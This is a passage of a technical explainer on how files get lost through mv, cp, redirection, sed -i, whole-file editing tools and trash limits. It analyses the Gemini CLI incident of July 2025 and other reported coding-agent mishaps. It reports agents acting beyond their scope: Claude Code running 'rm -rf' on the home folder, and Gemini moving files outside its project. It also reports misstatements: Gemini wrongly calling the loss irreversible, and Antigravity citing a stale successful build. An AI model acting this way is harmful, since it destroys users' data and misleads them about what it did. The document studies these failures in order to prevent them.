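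The `-n` option, or `--no-clobber`, skips existing files without a prompt, which seems a better fit for scripts and agents. In all the versions discussed here, it has kept existing files safe. But GNU has twice changed what `-n` reports when it skips a file. A command finishes with an exit status, a number that is zero for success and something else for failure, and scripts use it to decide what to do next. The changes affected both `mv` and `cp`, which belong to a GNU package called coreutils:

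| coreutils version | Exit status when `-n` skips a file | Error message |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 to 9.1 | Success | No |
| 9.2 (March 2023) | Failure | No |
| 9.3 and 9.4 (April and August 2023) | Failure | Yes |
| 9.5 (March 2024) to at least 9.7 | Success | No |

The first change caused an argument almost at once. Salvia Novella (2023), in *cp --no-clobber behavior has changed*, asked whether it was deliberate. Paul Eggert, one of the coreutils developers, replied that it was, and that it let programmers test whether `cp` had copied the data. He added that FreeBSD's `cp` already behaved this way. Sven Joachim expected the change to break several dozen packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Salvia Novella objected that a script could no longer tell a harmless skip from a real failure, such as a full disk, and that people would respond by ignoring all errors from the command.

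Both sides had a point, because people use `-n` in two ways and no single exit status suits both. A script might use it to install a settings file only if the user doesn't have one yet, so a skip is the desired outcome. If a script is moving files to names that should all be unused, a skip means that something has gone wrong.

In December 2023, a contributor to a mailing list archived by LibrePlanet (2023) argued that GNU should restore the old behavior because most users had not yet received the new one and so had not had a chance to complain. GNU restored it three months later. Debian's *NEWS*, a copy of the coreutils release notes, records the reversal and advises against using `-n` because it behaves differently across platforms.

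GNU's current online manual is partly out of date. Its entry for `-n` describes the option as failing silently when the target exists, which contradicts the release notes. Further down, the same page describes `-n` as deprecated and similar to a newer option that skips files *without* failing. Linux man-pages also describe `-n` as not causing a failure. The release notes are more reliable because they record the change itself.

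The difference matters in the missing-folder example. If an agent runs the three moves with `mv -n`, the first chapter becomes a file called `archive` and the other two stay where they were. Nothing is lost yet, but with a recent coreutils all three commands report success, so the agent may conclude that all three chapters are in `archive`. If it then deletes the remaining `ch*.txt` files as leftovers, the second and third chapters are lost.

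GNU's `--update=none`, added in version 9.3, skips existing files and reports success. `--update=none-fail`, added in 9.5, also skips them but prints an error and reports failure, so it is the better choice for an agent that expects every file to move. Version 9.5 of `cp` mistakenly rejected `none-fail` as an invalid option, which the developers fixed in 9.6. Older systems don't have these options, and POSIX includes neither them nor `-n`.

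A script could instead check whether the target exists and run `mv` only if it doesn't. This usually works, but another program might create the file between the check and the move. Linux has a variant of `rename` that avoids this problem if the file system supports it. It checks for the new name as part of the move itself and returns an error if the name is in use.

### Keeping the replaced file

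The `--backup` option, or `-b`, saves the old file under another name before the new one replaces it. By default, GNU's `mv` and `cp` add a tilde, so the old `report.txt` becomes `report.txt~`. This is the closest thing these commands have to a trash folder, but the saved file stays in the same directory as the new one, with no record of when or why it was replaced. The GNU commands do not accept `-b` together with `-n`.

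A simple backup preserves only the most recently overwritten file, because each new backup reuses the same name. If Ana had run her three moves with `mv -b`, the second command would have saved the first chapter as `archive~`. The third would then have saved the second chapter under that name, destroying the first. For two or more files, simple backups reduce the loss from *n* − 1 files to *n* − 2, so a loop that moved a hundred photographs onto one name would still destroy 98 of them.

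The `--backup=numbered` option gives each replaced file a new number, so Ana would keep all three chapters, two of them with numbers added to their names. Arch Linux's *MV(1)* (2026), which covers the April 2026 release, also lists an `existing` mode that makes numbered backups only for files that already have them. A user who wants to keep every version must therefore request numbered backups in the command or set them as the default.

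In coreutils 9.1, a bug made `mv --backup=simple f d/` save the old `d/f` as `f~` in the current folder instead of inside `d`, so a user looking beside the new file would not have found it. The developers fixed this in 9.2. Even when the backup is in the right place, someone who later runs `rm` on all files ending in a tilde will delete it.

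## The Gemini CLI incident of July 2025

In July 2025, news sites reported that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, had permanently deleted a user's files while moving them to a new folder. The user, Anuraag Gupta, seems to have found the files later at the top of his C: drive. They were therefore probably not lost to the missing-folder mistake, in which each moved file overwrites the one before it, although that explanation circulated with the story.

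### The request and the agent's commands

Gupta was a product lead at the cybersecurity company Cyware. According to Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025), he described himself as a product manager, not a developer, who was experimenting with "vibe coding" (getting an AI system to write software from plain-language instructions). AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) dates the incident to July 21.

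Gupta published an account and analysis of the session, titled *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. Programmers discussed it on the forum Hacker News, in a thread that frontpage has copied. They quoted the main parts of the session in their comments, and some tested the Windows commands themselves.

Gupta had set up a separate test folder, `claude-code-experiments`, apparently on his Desktop. He asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder "AI CLI experiments" and to move the files in it to "anuraag_xyz project". The agent reported that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in and went on to the second half of the request. It ran these two commands:

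```
mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

`mkdir` creates a folder, and the two dots stand for the folder one level up, here the Desktop. Gupta's request didn't say where the new folder should go. If the agent had created it inside the test folder, it wouldn't have needed to change anything outside its own project.

When the agent next listed the test folder, the files were gone but the subfolders were still there. A commenter called clippyplz explained that `move *` moves only the files directly inside a folder. The agent then tried to move the subfolders separately. After that, it couldn't find the new folder or anything it had moved.

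At the end of the session, the agent apologized for its "gross incompetence". It said that `mkdir` had probably failed silently, that it had misread the moves as successful, and that the files had gone to "an unknown location". It added that it was not allowed to search outside the project folder, which was now empty, and called the failure irreversible.

### Gupta's explanation

The apology blamed a failed `mkdir` but said nothing about files overwriting each other. That idea came from Gupta's analysis, which had four steps:

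1. `mkdir` failed, so there was no folder called "anuraag_xyz project".
2. The agent took the failure for a success and went ahead with the moves.
3. When the destination folder is missing, the Windows `move` command renames the file to the folder's intended name.
4. `move *` renamed the files one at a time, so each one replaced the one before, and only the last survived.

This is what happened to Ana's three chapters, except that a single command would have done all the damage. Gupta warned readers that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the analysis with the help of AI. He asked experts to tell him whether it was accurate.

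The agent's apology is weak evidence for any of these steps. In an exchange about a different agent, the commenter chowells argued that a model asked to explain its actions only produces what a person might say in that position. Another commenter, gpm, replied that the model can at least reread the record of the session, which sometimes contains more detail than the user can see. But rereading would have helped here only if a command had printed the files' real location.

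### Whether `mkdir` failed

The main evidence that `mkdir` failed is that the agent later couldn't find the folder. But `mkdir` normally prints an error when it fails. A commenter called Ukv pointed this out and, seeing no error, guessed that the command had created the folder in an unexpected place.

Gupta suggested that the many error codes `mkdir` can return might have confused the agent. Another commenter, gwynforthewyn, found this unconvincing, because programs usually check only whether the code is zero, which means success. He wondered instead whether Gemini CLI's sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can reach, had blocked `mkdir` from writing to the Desktop. This explanation fits poorly with the files having left the test folder, because a sandbox that stopped the agent from creating a folder on the Desktop should also have stopped it from moving files there.

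If Ukv is right, the agent correctly treated `mkdir` as successful. Its mistake was to assume that the folder was on the Desktop.

### Wildcard moves on Windows

Gupta's description of `move` is correct for a single file, and `mv` on Linux works the same way. He cited Microsoft's documentation for the renaming rule, but three commenters who read the page couldn't find it there. His analysis also wrongly placed the renamed file in the current folder. The path begins with two dots, so the file would go one level up, to the Desktop.

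The wildcard makes his explanation much harder to defend. Unlike `mv`, which gets a list of names from the shell, the Command Prompt's `move` receives the `*` itself and finds the matching files. What happens next therefore depends on how `move` works, and the commenters disagreed about that:

| Claim about `move` | Who made it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It asks before overwriting a file, except in a batch script | layer8 | Microsoft documents the rule, and fireattack posted a test showing the prompt |
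| It won't move several files to a missing folder | layer8 and Ukv | Both quote the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file", but neither posted a full test |
| It creates the missing folder and moves the files there | llm_nerd | The commenter called this easy to verify but posted no test |

The claims about missing folders can't both be right. The error message has better support, since two people quoted it in the same words, but no documentation or published test backs either claim. Which one is correct doesn't matter much for Gupta's case, because neither behavior would make the files overwrite one another. The files would have stayed in the test folder if `move` stopped with an error, or all be inside the new folder if it created one.

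The error message gives another reason to think that `mkdir` succeeded. If the test folder held several files, and `move` does refuse to send several files to a missing folder, then the destination must have existed somewhere other than where the agent later looked, because the files did leave.

The rule about prompts is less useful as evidence. layer8 acknowledged that the agent might have run its commands from a batch script, where `move` doesn't prompt before overwriting. Google's *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)* describes a different method, in which Gemini CLI runs a single command through the Command Prompt with `cmd.exe /c`. Microsoft's documentation doesn't specify whether `move` prompts in that case, so the lack of a prompt wouldn't rule out overwriting.

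A better test is to look for the one file that survives such a series of moves. By Gupta's account, it should have been on the Desktop, named "anuraag_xyz project" with no extension. clippyplz checked the output of the agent's commands, found no such file, and called its absence the "smoking gun".

Overwriting doesn't explain the missing subfolders either. If a file on the Desktop already had the name "anuraag_xyz project", Windows should have refused to replace it with a folder, and the subfolders would have stayed in the test folder. If nothing had that name, the first subfolder would have taken it and the others could have moved inside, assuming that `move` treats folders as `mv` does. Either way, the subfolders would not have overwritten each other, and something would have remained in the test folder or on the Desktop.

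### The files at the top of the C: drive

One commenter, daxfohl, reasoned that the files had to be somewhere and suggested looking in the root folder, the top-level folder of the drive. The last comment in the copied thread, by suttontom, supports this guess. It quotes a later note from Gupta on issue 4586, Gemini CLI's public GitHub issue about the case. In the note, Gupta apologizes for raising the alarm and reports finding the files in the root of C: after a deeper search.

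Gupta blamed the agent's messages and later analyses by Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for misleading him. He still considered the agent's behavior a bug, though a much less serious one.

The note comes second-hand, through a commenter who thought people were judging Gemini unfairly, but he quotes it at length and links to the original. In the quoted text, Gupta withdraws his own widely reported claim, which people seldom do without a reason. The note also explains why no surviving file appeared on the Desktop. The quoted passage doesn't make clear whether Gupta recovered every file, or whether the files were loose in the root or together in a folder.

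It also doesn't explain how they got there. One possibility is a fault in handling quotation marks. *Fix "filename, directory name, or volume label syntax is incorrect"* (Copilot, 2026), by GitHub's coding agent, described such a fault in an unrelated program built on Node.js. When Node.js passes on a command that contains quotation marks, it puts a backslash before each one. The Command Prompt doesn't use this convention, so it garbles the path.

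Gemini CLI also runs on Node.js. If it passed on commands in the same way, the following could have happened:

1. The model wrote `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`.
2. Node.js put the whole command in quotation marks and added a backslash before each of the inner marks.
3. The Command Prompt dropped the outer marks but treated the added backslashes as part of the path, which became `\..\anuraag_xyz project\`.
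4. As in the `rmdir` accidents, the leading backslash meant the top of the drive, and the two dots can't lead any higher. `mkdir` therefore created `C:\anuraag_xyz project` and reported no error.

The `move` command contained the same quoted path, so the files would have ended up in the same folder. This would explain the lack of an error, the empty test folder, the missing folder on the Desktop and the files in the root of C:. However, this is only a reconstruction, and nobody in the thread tested it on the version of Gemini CLI that Gupta used.

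Ukv suggested that Gemini CLI might have reached the test folder through a link stored elsewhere. The `*` would then match Gupta's files, while the two dots would lead to the folder containing the link. The files would end up in the root of C: only if the link was in the root or in a folder there, and Ukv had no evidence that Gemini CLI used such a link.

Faulty quotation marks have caused worse damage elsewhere. In *Cursor Deleted my D Drive*, a user reported that Cursor's agent had tried to remove a folder called `US`, which it had created by accident. It ran `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q "US""`, and the paths in the output showed that Windows was deleting from the top of the drive. The report doesn't cover how Gemini CLI handled quotation marks, but it does show that the damage depends on the command. Moving files to the wrong place leaves them intact for someone to find, whereas `rmdir /s /q`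 deletes whatever it reaches.

### How the story spread and what Google did

Mashable wrote that "a GitHub user" claimed the deletion had happened. Other outlets were less careful. The AI Incident Database lists a single report, from the technology site WinBuzzer, which describes the loss as permanent. LatestLY's *Gemini AI Blunder* called Gupta a software developer, although he had said he wasn't one.

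Google doesn't seem to have replied publicly to Gupta or announced a fix for his case. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) appears to describe a response from Google, "urgent patches" for Gemini CLI, but the entry's text is AI-generated and combines Gupta's report with a separate security flaw that could let attackers run commands and steal data. Patches for that flaw would not necessarily have changed how the agent moves files.

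According to kaluchi (2026), a contributor to Gemini CLI, a change dated October 16, 2025 switched the tool's default shell on Windows from the Command Prompt to PowerShell. PowerShell's `move` doesn't overwrite files by default, so a series of moves to a missing folder, the kind of accident Gupta described, would no longer destroy one file after another. kaluchi doesn't connect the change with Gupta's report.

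The new default had its own quotation problem, because Windows PowerShell 5.1, an older version, drops quotation marks inside an argument when it starts another program. In April 2026, kaluchi proposed running Gemini CLI's commands through PowerShell 7 to avoid this. Google has since announced in *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* that it is moving users to a newer command-line agent.

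### Checking the result of each command

Gupta proposed a read-after-write check, in which the agent reads the file system after every command that changes files and confirms the change before running the next command. The proposal is sound even though his explanation of the incident probably isn't. The agent went on to move the subfolders without confirming that the first files had reached their destination, which would have been a mistake whatever `mkdir` had done.

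After the first move, the agent listed the test folder and found that the files had gone. It needed to check the destination instead, because the test folder would have looked the same whether the files had arrived on the Desktop, landed in the root of C: or overwritten one another.

The timing matters just as much, because reading a folder can't bring back a file that a previous command has destroyed:

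| What goes wrong | Check right after `mkdir` | Check after all the moves |
|---|---|---|
| The folder doesn't exist, and the agent moves *n* files one at a time | Prevents the loss | Finds one file, after *n* − 1 are gone |
| `mkdir` creates the folder in the wrong place | Prevents the misplaced move | Shows that something is wrong while the files still exist |
| The destination folder already contains a file with the same name | Reveals the conflict, if the agent compares the names | Comes after the old file has been overwritten |

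Checking for the folder right after `mkdir` puts no data at risk, since creating a folder doesn't destroy anything. If the agent moves files one at a time, it should also check after the first move. If the folder is missing at that point, no data has been lost yet, because the first file has only been renamed.

Gupta's files seem to have survived, so a check before the move would probably not have saved any of them, but it could have kept them out of the root of C: and spared Gupta the search. It might also have prevented the agent from declaring an irreversible loss when the files were still on the disk, the opposite error to false reversibility.

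Checking the exit status wouldn't have been enough, because `mkdir` would have reported success even if it had created the folder in the wrong place. Gupta also recommended testing whether the folder existed before creating it, but llm_nerd objected that this adds little, because `mkdir` already reports an error if the folder exists.

Even a check that reads the destination can go wrong if it uses the same faulty path. Suppose the agent had run this command after `mkdir`:

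```
dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

`dir` lists the contents of a folder. If the Command Prompt misread the quoted path the same way both times, `dir` would have found the new folder in the root of C: and reported no error. An agent that checked only whether the command succeeded would have continued with the move. `dir` also prints the full path of the folder it lists, so an agent that compared this path with the intended one could have caught the mistake.

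Ending the destination with a backslash is a simpler precaution against a missing folder. When fireattack tried this with a single file, Windows gave an error that it couldn't find the path and did not move the file. The backslash would not have helped if the folder existed in the wrong place.

The agent's permissions could also have kept it from confirming that the files arrived. It repeatedly said that it could see and work with files only inside the project folder, yet its shell commands moved files out of that folder. An agent that can't list a destination can't check what it has moved there, so it should ask the user before moving anything there, or create the new folder inside the project.

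## Redirection and in-place rewriting

A command that only sorts or searches text can destroy a file if its output goes to the wrong place. These commands normally print their results in the terminal. The `>` character redirects the results to a file, so `sort names.txt > sorted.txt` saves an alphabetical list as `sorted.txt`.

The shell handles the redirection before it starts `sort`. If `sorted.txt` already exists, the shell truncates it to zero length, according to GNU's manual for Bash, the usual shell on Linux. The POSIX standard specifies the same order.

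### Sorting a file onto itself

Ana has a list of interviewees in `names.txt` and wants it in alphabetical order under the same name. She types `sort names.txt > names.txt`.

1. The shell opens `names.txt` for writing and cuts it to zero length.
2. The shell starts `sort` and connects its output to `names.txt`.
3. `sort` opens `names.txt` for reading and finds no lines.
4. `sort` has nothing to write, so it finishes and reports success.

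Ana now has an empty file and no error message. A second hard link to the file wouldn't have saved the list, because the shell, like `cp`, empties the existing file instead of replacing it with a new one.

Some programs detect that their output is being redirected onto their own input, but too late to save the file. In an example from Putorius, a Linux tutorial site, `grep`, which searches for lines of text, printed an error explaining that the input file was also the output, but the file was already empty.

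The same order of events means that a command can fail and still erase the contents of its output file. Suppose Ana mistypes `sort` and runs `srot draft.txt > report.txt`. The shell empties `report.txt`, looks for a program called `srot`, and reports that it can't find one. Ana might reasonably conclude from the error that nothing happened. Redirecting a script's output to a file also empties that file, even if the script crashes on its first line.

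Typing `> report.txt` in a shell, with no command before it, empties the file and returns a success status. A safeguard that checks for dangerous program names would find none in that line.

If Ana had used `>>` instead of `>`, the shell would have added the output to the end of the file without emptying it. `sort names.txt >> names.txt` would leave the original list in place, followed by a sorted copy, and she could delete the half she didn't want. A user who means to append but types only one `>` replaces the file's contents.

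`sort` can also write its result back to the input file with the `-o` option. With `sort -o names.txt names.txt`, the program opens the output file itself, normally after reading all the input, so the list survives. The exception is `-m`, which merges files that are already sorted and can start writing before it has read everything. GNU's *sort* manual page still recommends a separate output file in many cases, because a crash or disk error during the sort could lose data. Eggert (2016) added that warning after a user reported the problem.

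### The same mistake in a program

A program can make this mistake in a single line. The following Python code is meant to read a file, change its text with a function called `transform`, and save the result:

```
open(path, "w").write(transform(open(path, "r").read()))
```

Opening an existing file in Python with mode `"w"`, for writing, erases its contents immediately, before the program writes anything (D'Aprano, 2015, *Opening the file in writing mode*).

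A reader might expect Python to start with the innermost part of the line, which reads the file. But Python's *Evaluation order*, from an early edition of the language's manual, gives the rule as left to right. That also applies to the function being called, which Python works out before the values in its parentheses. In Palard and Biwer's thread *Error in documentation of "6.14 Evaluation order"*, a short test confirmed this by printing a number as Python reached each part of a call. The line therefore runs as follows:

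1. `open(path, "w")` empties the file, and Python looks up its `write` function.
2. `open(path, "r").read()` reads the file and returns an empty text.
3. `transform` runs on the empty text.
4. `write` saves whatever `transform` returned.

Reading the file on a separate line first fixes only part of the problem:

```
text = open(path, "r").read()
open(path, "w").write(transform(text))
```

`transform` now gets the real text, but Python still empties the file before `transform` runs. If `transform` crashes, the file stays empty. A safer program opens the file for writing only after the new text is ready.

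### Editing with `sed -i`

`sed` edits text according to short instructions. `sed 's/Figure/Fig./g' thesis.txt` prints the thesis with every "Figure" changed to "Fig.", and adding `-i` saves the result under the original name. Although this is called editing "in place", *Command-Line Options*, a page of GNU's `sed` manual, explains that `sed` writes the new text to a temporary file, then renames that file over the original.

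`sed -i` therefore behaves more like `mv` than like a redirection:

| | `>` or Python's `"w"` | GNU `sed -i` |
|---|---|---|
| **When the old contents go** | Before the new ones exist | After `sed` has written the new ones |
| **If the file is read-only** | The command fails | `sed` replaces the file anyway |
| **If the file has a second name** | Both names lead to the new contents | The second name keeps the old contents |
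| **If the name is a symbolic link** | The linked file changes | A new file replaces the link |

Some users are surprised that `sed` can replace a read-only file (see the row on read-only files). Mironov (2021) reported this as a bug, and the reply was that `sed` never writes to the original file. As with `mv`, the user only needs permission to change the folder.

`sed -i` makes no backup unless the user adds a suffix. For example, `sed -i.bak` saves the old version of `thesis.txt` as `thesis.txt.bak`. GNU `sed` writes a new backup on every run, even if it changes nothing. If Ana runs a faulty command and then runs it again to see what went wrong, the second backup replaces the good one with the damaged text.

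The options are also easy to get wrong. `sed -Ei` enables extended regular expressions and edits the file without a backup, but `sed -iE` treats the `E` as a backup suffix. Adding `-n` can be worse, because it stops `sed` from printing lines automatically. GNU warns that `sed -ni 's/foo/bar/' FILE` leaves the file empty, because `sed` prints nothing to the temporary file.

A search-and-replace can look reversible when it isn't, even if no text is missing. Running it in reverse restores the file only if the replacement text didn't already occur there. If Ana had written "Fig." in some places before replacing every "Figure" with "Fig.", changing every "Fig." back to "Figure" would alter those too, and she couldn't tell from the file which ones were original.

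### Tools that write the whole file

Coding agents use two kinds of editing tool. One replaces a passage within a file, and the other overwrites the whole file with new text from the model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found that Gemini CLI and Cline have both kinds.

Suppose Ana asks an agent to change one setting in a 400-line script. With a tool that rewrites the whole file, the model has to reproduce the other 399 lines. If it leaves out a function, or writes "the rest stays the same" in place of half the script, the tool successfully saves that version over the original, and the omitted lines are lost.

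*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how well models preserve documents when they have to output the modified files in full. Each edit was paired with its reverse, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and merging it again, so a perfect model would end up with the original. After 20 edits, the three strongest of the 19 models tested had lost an average of 25% of the content, by a score that counts both missing and altered details. They had lost 3% to 6% after the first two edits.

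The results varied widely by type of document. Seventeen of the models preserved Python code without loss, so agents may be more likely to damage notes, records and other non-code files than programs. Newer models may do better than those tested.

Four of the models scored an average of 6 points lower with tools for reading files, writing files and running code than without them. But the models tended to write files rather than run code that could make a targeted change, and Laban and colleagues describe their setup as basic. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tools built to replace a single passage.

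Such tools can check an edit before applying it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an Edit tool that replaces one piece of text with another. The old text must match the file exactly, including spaces, and must appear only once unless the edit is set to replace every copy. Otherwise, the tool returns an error and leaves the file unchanged. The model can still delete too much by including it in the passage to replace, but the rest of the file stays in place without the model having to reproduce it.

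The software described in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) also rejects an edit if the model has read only part of the file, or if the file has changed since the model read it. Both rules would be especially useful for whole-file writes, because a model that has seen only the first half of a script can't reproduce the second half, and one working from an old copy would erase whatever Ana had typed since.

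According to *SWE-Edit* (2026), replacing a passage can fail over a difference in spacing, while rewriting the whole file is more robust for complicated restructuring but costly and error-prone for long files. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly recommends that agents keep full rewrites for new files and for changes that affect the whole file. It aims to reduce cost, and for small changes it suggests `sed -i` as one option, without mentioning a backup suffix.

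The same tool can also edit part of a file or replace all of it. *ChainSWE* (2026) describes an editor in which the model writes the text to find in one block and its replacement in another. If the first block is empty, the editor replaces the entire file with the contents of the second. A model that left the first block blank by mistake could therefore reduce a long file to a few lines.

Agents can also write a whole file through the shell with a here-document, where the new text follows the command and ends at a marker:

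```
cat > prices.md <<EOF
The basic plan costs $5 a month.
EOF
```

This command empties any existing `prices.md` and also damages the new text. The shell treats `$5` as a variable, which is normally empty here, so the saved sentence has no price. Quoting the first marker, as in `<<'EOF'`, prevents this substitution. If the text ends before the closing marker, POSIX recommends but doesn't require that the shell treat this as an error, so some shells may save the incomplete file.

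### The Antigravity rewrite

In mid-2026, _Z11 reported on Google's developer forum that Antigravity had run a command equivalent to the one-line Python example above on a batch of files (*Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*). The agent was reorganizing firmware, the software built into a device. The command affected about 54 C files, reducing many to a single newline character, and the version-control program Git showed roughly 6,000 deleted lines.

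The single newline fits the explanation, because a function that makes sure every file ends with a line break would turn empty text into exactly one newline.

The agent had reported a successful build, meaning that the code compiled, but _Z11 noticed that the build had run before the rewrite, so the result did not apply to the rewritten files.

The user then tried "Undo changes up to this point", which had no visible effect and gave no error. An agent's undo feature may not cover changes made by shell commands, but the post doesn't establish whether that was the reason. Restoring the project from Git brought the files back but lost the user's uncommitted work (changes not yet saved to Git's history).

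Someone replied in the thread that they couldn't reproduce the problem and asked for the prompt, the Antigravity version, the operating system and any logs. This is only weak evidence against the report, because a model can write different code each time it gets a task, and the person replying didn't have the original prompt. Anyone can confirm that the Python line empties a file, but the claims that Antigravity ran it and that Undo failed rest on one anonymous user's account.

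If the account is accurate, the agent misunderstood what the line would do. It presumably meant to keep the code and change parts of it, so the lack of a copy in any trash folder didn't affect its decision. The checks built into editing tools wouldn't have applied, because Python opened the files directly.

### The `noclobber` setting

In most shells on Linux and macOS, `set -o noclobber` prevents `>` from overwriting an existing file. If Ana turns it on and runs `sort names.txt > names.txt`, the shell reports an error before it opens the file or starts `sort`, leaving her list unchanged. Greg's Wiki's *Use of noclobber* recommends the setting for people who might type `>` when they mean `>>`.

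When `noclobber` is set, a user can still overwrite a file by typing `>|` instead of `>`. This is better than turning the setting off because it affects only one redirection and is visible in the command.

The setting is off by default, and it covers only the shell's own `>`. It has no effect on `cp`, `mv`, `sed -i` or a Python program, so it wouldn't have prevented the Antigravity loss. A script that runs in a new shell normally doesn't inherit it.

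Whether `noclobber` protects against a coding agent depends on how the agent's software starts the shell. Claude Code reads the user's shell startup file at the beginning of a session and applies the options set there to every Bash command, so a `noclobber` setting in that file should carry over. The model could still respond to the error by switching to `>|`, much as someone in PowerShell might add `-Force`.

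### Writing a temporary file first

A more general precaution is to write the new version under a different name and replace the old one only after checking it:

```
sort names.txt > names.new &&
test -s names.new &&
mv names.new names.txt
```

The `&&` runs the next command only if the previous one succeeded, and `test -s` succeeds only if the file isn't empty. If `sort` crashes or the disk fills up, the shell doesn't run `mv`, and `names.txt` stays unchanged. When `mv` runs, the replacement is atomic, so no other program reads a partly written list.

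The temporary file has to be on the same file system as the original, because a failed move between file systems can lose the old version, as in the example of Ana's USB stick. Putorius's tutorial puts the temporary file in `/tmp`, which works but may be on a different file system. The temporary name should also be unused, because the first `>` would empty any existing file with that name.

moreutils' *sponge(1)* describes a small program that simplifies this. In `grep -v '^#' cities.txt | sponge cities.txt`, `sponge` collects all of `grep`'s output before it writes to the file, and renames a temporary file into place when it can. But it doesn't check whether the text is right.

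Writing to a temporary file and then renaming it protects against a half-written file, but not against a complete file with the wrong contents. The faulty `sed -ni` command already works this way, and it successfully replaces the original with an empty file. A whole-file tool that does the same could replace a full script with a model's shortened version.

The check before the rename therefore has to suit the task. `test -s` would catch an empty file but would have passed the Antigravity files, since a file with one newline isn't empty. A sorted list should normally have as many lines as the original, so Ana could compare the two counts. For an edited program, the agent could list the differences between the versions and look for deletions that the task doesn't explain. _Z11 suggested stopping automatically when many files suddenly shrink. That would probably have caught this case after the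 first few files, but it would also interrupt a legitimate clean-up.

No such check catches every mistake, so it is worth keeping the old version too. On systems with GNU `mv`, Ana can do this by replacing the last line with `mv --backup=numbered names.new names.txt`.

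## When the trash itself does not keep the file

A file that reaches the trash can still disappear from it. The user can restore the file only while all of these conditions hold:

1. The drive has a trash, and the file went into it.
2. The file fits within any size limit, and later deletions haven't pushed it out.
3. The retention period (the time for which the system keeps a trashed file), if there is one, hasn't ended.
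4. Nobody has emptied the trash.

If any condition fails, the user is in much the same position as after running `rm`. Emptying the trash is the familiar way to lose a file from it, but size limits and retention periods can also remove files automatically.

### Size limits on Windows

The Recycle Bin has a maximum size on each drive. When the bin is full, Windows permanently deletes the oldest files in it to make room for new ones, as ElevenForum's *Change Maximum Size for Recycle Bin in Windows 11* explains.

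The default limit depends on the user's disk quota, the amount of space that an administrator lets one account use. Microsoft's *What is the default size of the Recycle Bin* shows why it doesn't depend on the size of the drive. Five percent of a one-terabyte drive is about 51 GB, so a user with a 15 GB quota could fill all of it with deleted files and have no room left for documents. According to *Configure Maximum Size For Recycle Bin In Windows*, the limit since Windows Vista has been 10% of the first 40 GB of the quota and 5% of the rest. For a quota *Q* of at least 40 GB, that gives:

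limit = 4 GB + 5% × (*Q* − 40 GB)

A user with a 15 GB quota gets a limit of 1.5 GB. Without a quota, Windows presumably uses the size of the drive, which would give 27 GB on a 500 GB drive.

When someone deletes a file larger than the Recycle Bin's size limit, Windows asks whether to delete it permanently. Users can also lower the limit or turn the bin off. Microsoft's *Recently, some students cannot find back their deleted files* attributes the losses to a setting that removes files immediately instead of moving them to the bin.

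Because of this limit, a coding agent can cause permanent deletions even when it sends files to the Recycle Bin. Suppose an agent sends 25 GB of old build files to a bin with a 27 GB limit. The build files can be restored, but Windows may have permanently deleted the user's own older files from the bin to make room.

### Automatic emptying

Windows can also remove files from the bin by age, through a clean-up feature called Storage Sense. Users can set it to delete files after 1, 14, 30 or 60 days, or never, according to the University of Hawaii's *Auto-Deleting Files in Recycle Bin*. Policy text quoted on Microsoft Learn gives 30 days as the default.

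Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether Storage Sense is on by default. *Manage drive space with Storage Sense* says that it is off, but that Windows may turn it on and notify the user if the drive runs low on space and the user has never changed the setting. Microsoft's page for administrators says that it is on and runs when space is low. The difference is small in practice, because on either account a PC with plenty of free space keeps its deleted files. On a nearly full drive, it is safer to assume that Storage Sense may remove them after 30 days.

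Storage Sense works only on the system drive, usually C:. Files deleted from a D: drive stay in that drive's bin until the bin fills up or someone empties it.

Suppose Ana deletes a 3 GB recording from her Windows laptop on March 4, 2026. The laptop has a single 500 GB drive and no quota, and she has set Storage Sense to run every day and remove files after 30 days. The recording fits in the bin, and its 30 days end on April 3. She can restore it on March 20 unless she has emptied the bin or deleted enough other files to push it out. By April 10 it is gone. With Storage Sense off, it might still be there a year later. If her university managed the laptop and gave her a 15 GB quota, the recording would never have entered the bin, and Windows would have prompted her on March 4 to confirm that she wanted to delete it permanently.

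The Mac has a similar setting that removes files from the Trash after 30 days. It is off by default, according to AppleInsider's *How to turn on Empty Trash Automatically in macOS Sequoia*. MacSales' *macOS Sierra Tip Auto Empty Your Trash After 30 Days* explains that each file's 30 days start on the day it goes into the Trash, so the Mac never empties everything at once. GNOME's "Automatically Delete Trash Content" is also off by default, and its period is 30 days unless the user chooses another.

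An agent can empty the trash too, even without meaning to. Docker, a company that makes software for isolating programs, recounts a Reddit user's report from December 2025 about Anthropic's Claude Code. Asked to clean up an old project, the agent ran this command:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The `~/` at the end stands for the user's home folder, so the command deleted far more than the three project folders. Because the main trash folder on macOS and Linux is inside the home folder, a command like this can also destroy files the user trashed earlier.

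### Drives without a trash

According to Ask Leo!'s *Why Aren't Deleted Files Always Moved into the Recycle Bin?*, USB flash drives and network drives typically have no Recycle Bin on Windows, while some external hard drives have one and others don't. A Mac keeps a separate hidden trash folder on an external drive. Files trashed from that drive appear in the Trash only while it is connected, so someone who unplugs it may think the files are gone.

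People often lose files this way from shared folders on a company's server. Condusiv's *Why Deleted Files from Network Shares Don't Go to the Recycle Bin* says that in most Windows Server environments, files deleted from a network share skip the Recycle Bin. Condusiv sells software for this problem, but its account agrees with the one from Ask Leo!.

A Documents folder stored on a server is an exception. Microsoft's *Why do network servers sometimes show up as a Recycle Bin Location?* (2014) explains that when an administrator redirects the folder there, Windows creates a Recycle Bin location on the network for files deleted from it. The Recycle Bin window shows these files alongside those from the computer's own drives. An employee who restores a file from Documents this way might wrongly expect to be able to restore files deleted from a shared folder on the same server.

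### Servers, containers and separate accounts

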